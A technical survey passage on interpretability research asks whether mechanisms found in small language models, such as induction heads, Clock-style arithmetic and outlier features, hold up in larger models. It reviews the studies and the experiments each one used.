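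"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Across 34 models, this difference grew abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time made the difference grow at that time instead. In small models, removing the heads after training greatly reduced the difference.

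The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational. They relied partly on the argument that many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

A year later, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found a second candidate, attention heads in GPT-J whose outputs carry a compact code for the task. Adding the code for "give the antonym" makes a model produce antonyms without any examples. Some of these function-vector heads resembled induction heads on prompts with examples but not on repeated random tokens, the standard test for induction heads.

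Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They scored each head as a possible function-vector head in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer show the task.
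3. Replace the head's output with the average and measure how much this favours the correct answer.

The strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads were mostly different, but the two scores were related. In most models, a top function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the best induction heads could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

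They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing the two types widened with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, removing either type had similar effects, so a study of that model alone would have missed the difference.

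The measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though less clearly as models grew. The original finding therefore holds in part, but the inference from this loss difference to the ability to learn a task from examples failed.

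A later experiment suggests why the two measures disagree. Kapl and colleagues removed heads from models with 3 billion parameters and recorded the increase in loss at each position. After the early tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. If removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference between the two losses stays the same. A measure based on that difference therefore shows no effect, even though the model has become worse throughout the text.

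The evidence that function-vector heads matter more in larger models comes from the removal experiments. Function-vector scores have no clear trend with model size. They were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size, and very low in Llama 2. The study included only one Llama model, so its results can't establish whether these heads also matter more in larger models within the Llama family.

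Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through Pythia's training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, researchers who study small or briefly trained models may see mostly the earlier stage.

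*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) confirmed that function-vector heads matter for tasks that require more than copying. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divided them into heads that write the task information and heads that partly cancel it, a pattern that recurred in three Pythia models on two kinds of task. Counting function-vector heads without separating the two groups could therefore be misleading.

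The balance between the two mechanisms also depends on how developers build a model. Kapl and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary model with 36 layers, a grown model that started with four layers and added more by copying blocks of them, and a looped model that applied eight of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

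One possible reason is that ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network, which had learned induction before the first copying step. A trend that Yin and Steinhardt measured in ordinary models may therefore be a poor guide to models that reuse layers.

### From modular addition to ordinary arithmetic

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network represents each number by an angle on a circle, so it can add two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2 because the combined angle passes the top of the dial. The network can find the combined angle by multiplying and subtracting sines and cosines:

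cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Later work called this the Clock algorithm. It wasn't universal even among one-layer models, since Zhong and colleagues found some that seemed to use a different method, which they named Pizza.

Two groups studied ordinary arithmetic in nearly the same set of language models and came to different conclusions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) analysed GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 feed-forward neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, one raised the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range. For 226 − 68, several such rules each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer.

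Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table of answers.

In Pythia-6.9B, these rules were already the main source of correct answers at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. This counts against the idea that the model first learns a clean algorithm like the Clock and later abandons it, although earlier checkpoints could have been different.

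In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 37 has the same position as 7, 17 and 27, so that circle encodes the last digit.

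To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced the activation for a number with the nearest point on the helix. The table gives the resulting increase in the correct answer's score. For comparison, they also used the full original activation, its first nine principal components and a nine-term polynomial.

| Task | Full activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
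| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect for addition but only 66% for multiplication, where the principal components did better, so the models must also use other information about numbers. The result for addition is convincing because a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, which shows that the formula could not fit just any ordering.

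Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, so the evidence is stronger for the Clock's input and output than for the calculation between them. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

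Unlike the Clock, ordinary addition also needs information beyond the circles. All four periods divide 100, so the circles give 37 and 137 exactly the same position, and the model has to distinguish them using the straight part of the helix or some other signal.

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 7 follows a heuristic, but it can get the last digit from the helix's circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons in GPT-J varied with the same periods as the helix. The accounts differ mainly on whether the model first computes a general representation of the sum. The date experiments by Feucht and colleagues support the view that it does, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, which used ordinary addition to count months.

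The small-model finding was therefore a partial success. It correctly pointed to periodic codes, which researchers found in three model families, but it did not predict the straight component, the many overlapping rules or the particular periods, which suit decimal notation. The result may not extend to every family. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it needs extra steps to combine them.

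### Outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters

Some claims are about model size itself. In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Dettmers and colleagues studied outlier features, channels that hold unusually large values for many tokens and in many layers. These channels increase rounding error when developers store activations as 8-bit integers to save memory. If the largest value in a vector is 1.27, the integers can represent steps of 0.01. If the largest is 127, the steps are 1, and every value between -0.5 and 0.5 rounds to zero.

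Dettmers and colleagues reported a sudden increase in outlier features between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of layers with these outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. Simple 8-bit rounding also began to fail at about this size. Large transformers therefore seemed to have a property that small ones lacked.

The paper's own data already suggested another reading. The outliers increased gradually when plotted against perplexity instead of parameter count. The models also came from several families with different training recipes.

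In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with about 6 billion parameters, varying the weight decay, dropout, gradient clipping and 16-bit number format. These settings strongly affected how much accuracy a model lost after 8-bit rounding. With favourable settings, models of up to 52 billion parameters lost very little.

Dettmers and colleagues may have measured their models correctly, but the threshold they found was specific to those models and their training, so it isn't a general law of size. The survey of maximum activations by Chen and colleagues also found no steady increase with size within Gemma 2. That comparison is only indirect, because massive activations affect a few tokens and outlier features affect many.

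### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues avoided extrapolating from small models by studying how a large one, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions. They found that standard methods such as activation patching still worked at this size, and used them to identify a small set of important components. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right option and raise that letter's score.

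They then tried to identify the features these heads attend to. On ordinary questions with options A to D, they could compress the heads' queries and keys into a few dimensions without harming performance. These dimensions seemed to encode an option's place in the list, such as "second item".

If that were the whole explanation, replacing A, B, C and D with random letters should make no difference, because the second option would still be second. But with random labels, the explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour, so the heads must also use other information, possibly including the identity of the letters. The simplified transformers that Friedman and colleagues studied failed in a similar way.

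This failure appeared when the inputs changed, while the model stayed the same. Lieberum and colleagues detected it only because they tried an unusual input format. DeepMind has not released Chinchilla's weights, so outside researchers cannot look for further exceptions.

### Different failures call for different checks

Testing a larger model is not always the best way to find a weakness in a small-model theory. In most of these cases, an experiment that needed fewer resources could have given some warning.

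| Kind of failure | Case | An earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers did not find the mechanism | Gradient descent in attention layers | Train the small model on ordinary text |
| The mechanism exists but no longer dominates | Induction heads | Compare it with a rival mechanism at several sizes |
| The finding depends on the recipe | Outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters | Vary the training settings at one size |
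| The account holds only for narrow inputs | Correct letter heads | Change the format of the task |

Some cases belong in more than one row. The importance of induction heads depends on the model's size and on whether it reuses layers. The periodic code for arithmetic exists in language models, but the original account is incomplete.

The distinction affects what a researcher can still predict. If a mechanism is no longer dominant, a theory of it may still predict where it appears and what it does, as Olsson and colleagues' theory does for the loss at late tokens. If a finding depends on the training recipe, it may hold for any new model trained similarly, whatever its size. If researchers have not found the mechanism, the theory cannot make such predictions until someone identifies the conditions that produce it.

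### Extrapolating interpretability measures

A more cautious approach is to measure a quantity at several sizes, fit a trend, and predict its value in a larger model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this successfully with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

Steerling-8B has an extra module between its last transformer layer and its output. The module expresses the final vector in terms of human-labelled concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, plus a remainder. Each concept contributes separately to every token's score, so a user can see and adjust its contribution. Steerling-8B is also a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one.

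Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. They included ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, both with and without the concept module. They then fitted the form that the Chinchilla study had used:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data and the other constants come from the fit. The prediction for Steerling-8B's loss was within 0.11 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.

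An error of 0.11 corresponds to about 12% in perplexity, so the forecast is useful but not very precise. The loss also measures how well the model predicts text, not how interpretable it is. Four measures of interpretability are more relevant here, including how accurately the model recognizes concepts and how much of its prediction passes through them. All four improved with more computing power, and results from the small models predicted three of them within tight bounds.

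These results are evidence that interpretability measures can follow regular trends. But Madsen and colleagues trained their models to be interpretable, and models usually get better with scale at what their training rewards. Ordinary training applies no such pressure to preserve the mechanisms researchers find. Barez and colleagues warn that, for models in general, the gap between what they can do and what people understand about them may widen with scale.

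A trend can also continue in larger models while its meaning changes. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores were similar in models of all sizes, but that in larger models the induction heads' contribution to learning from examples had fallen to about that of random heads. Someone who extrapolated the scores from small models would have predicted the larger models' scores well, but might have wrongly concluded that the heads were equally important at every size. To detect such a change, researchers have to extrapolate the effect of removing the heads as well as the strength of their attention pattern.

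Most of these tests stop far below the size of the largest models. Yin and Steinhardt stopped at about 7 billion parameters, as did Shen and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 8 billion. Nikankin and colleagues went up to 70 billion, the size of Chinchilla. Yin and Steinhardt's largest model is 100 times the size of their smallest, but a model with a trillion parameters would be more than 140 times the size of their largest. Extending their trend that far would mean extrapolating over a wider range than they measured.

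Researchers could test part of that range now, because Meta has released Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If the trend continues, removing induction heads while keeping the best function-vector heads should harm learning from examples no more than removing random heads does, even in the largest model.
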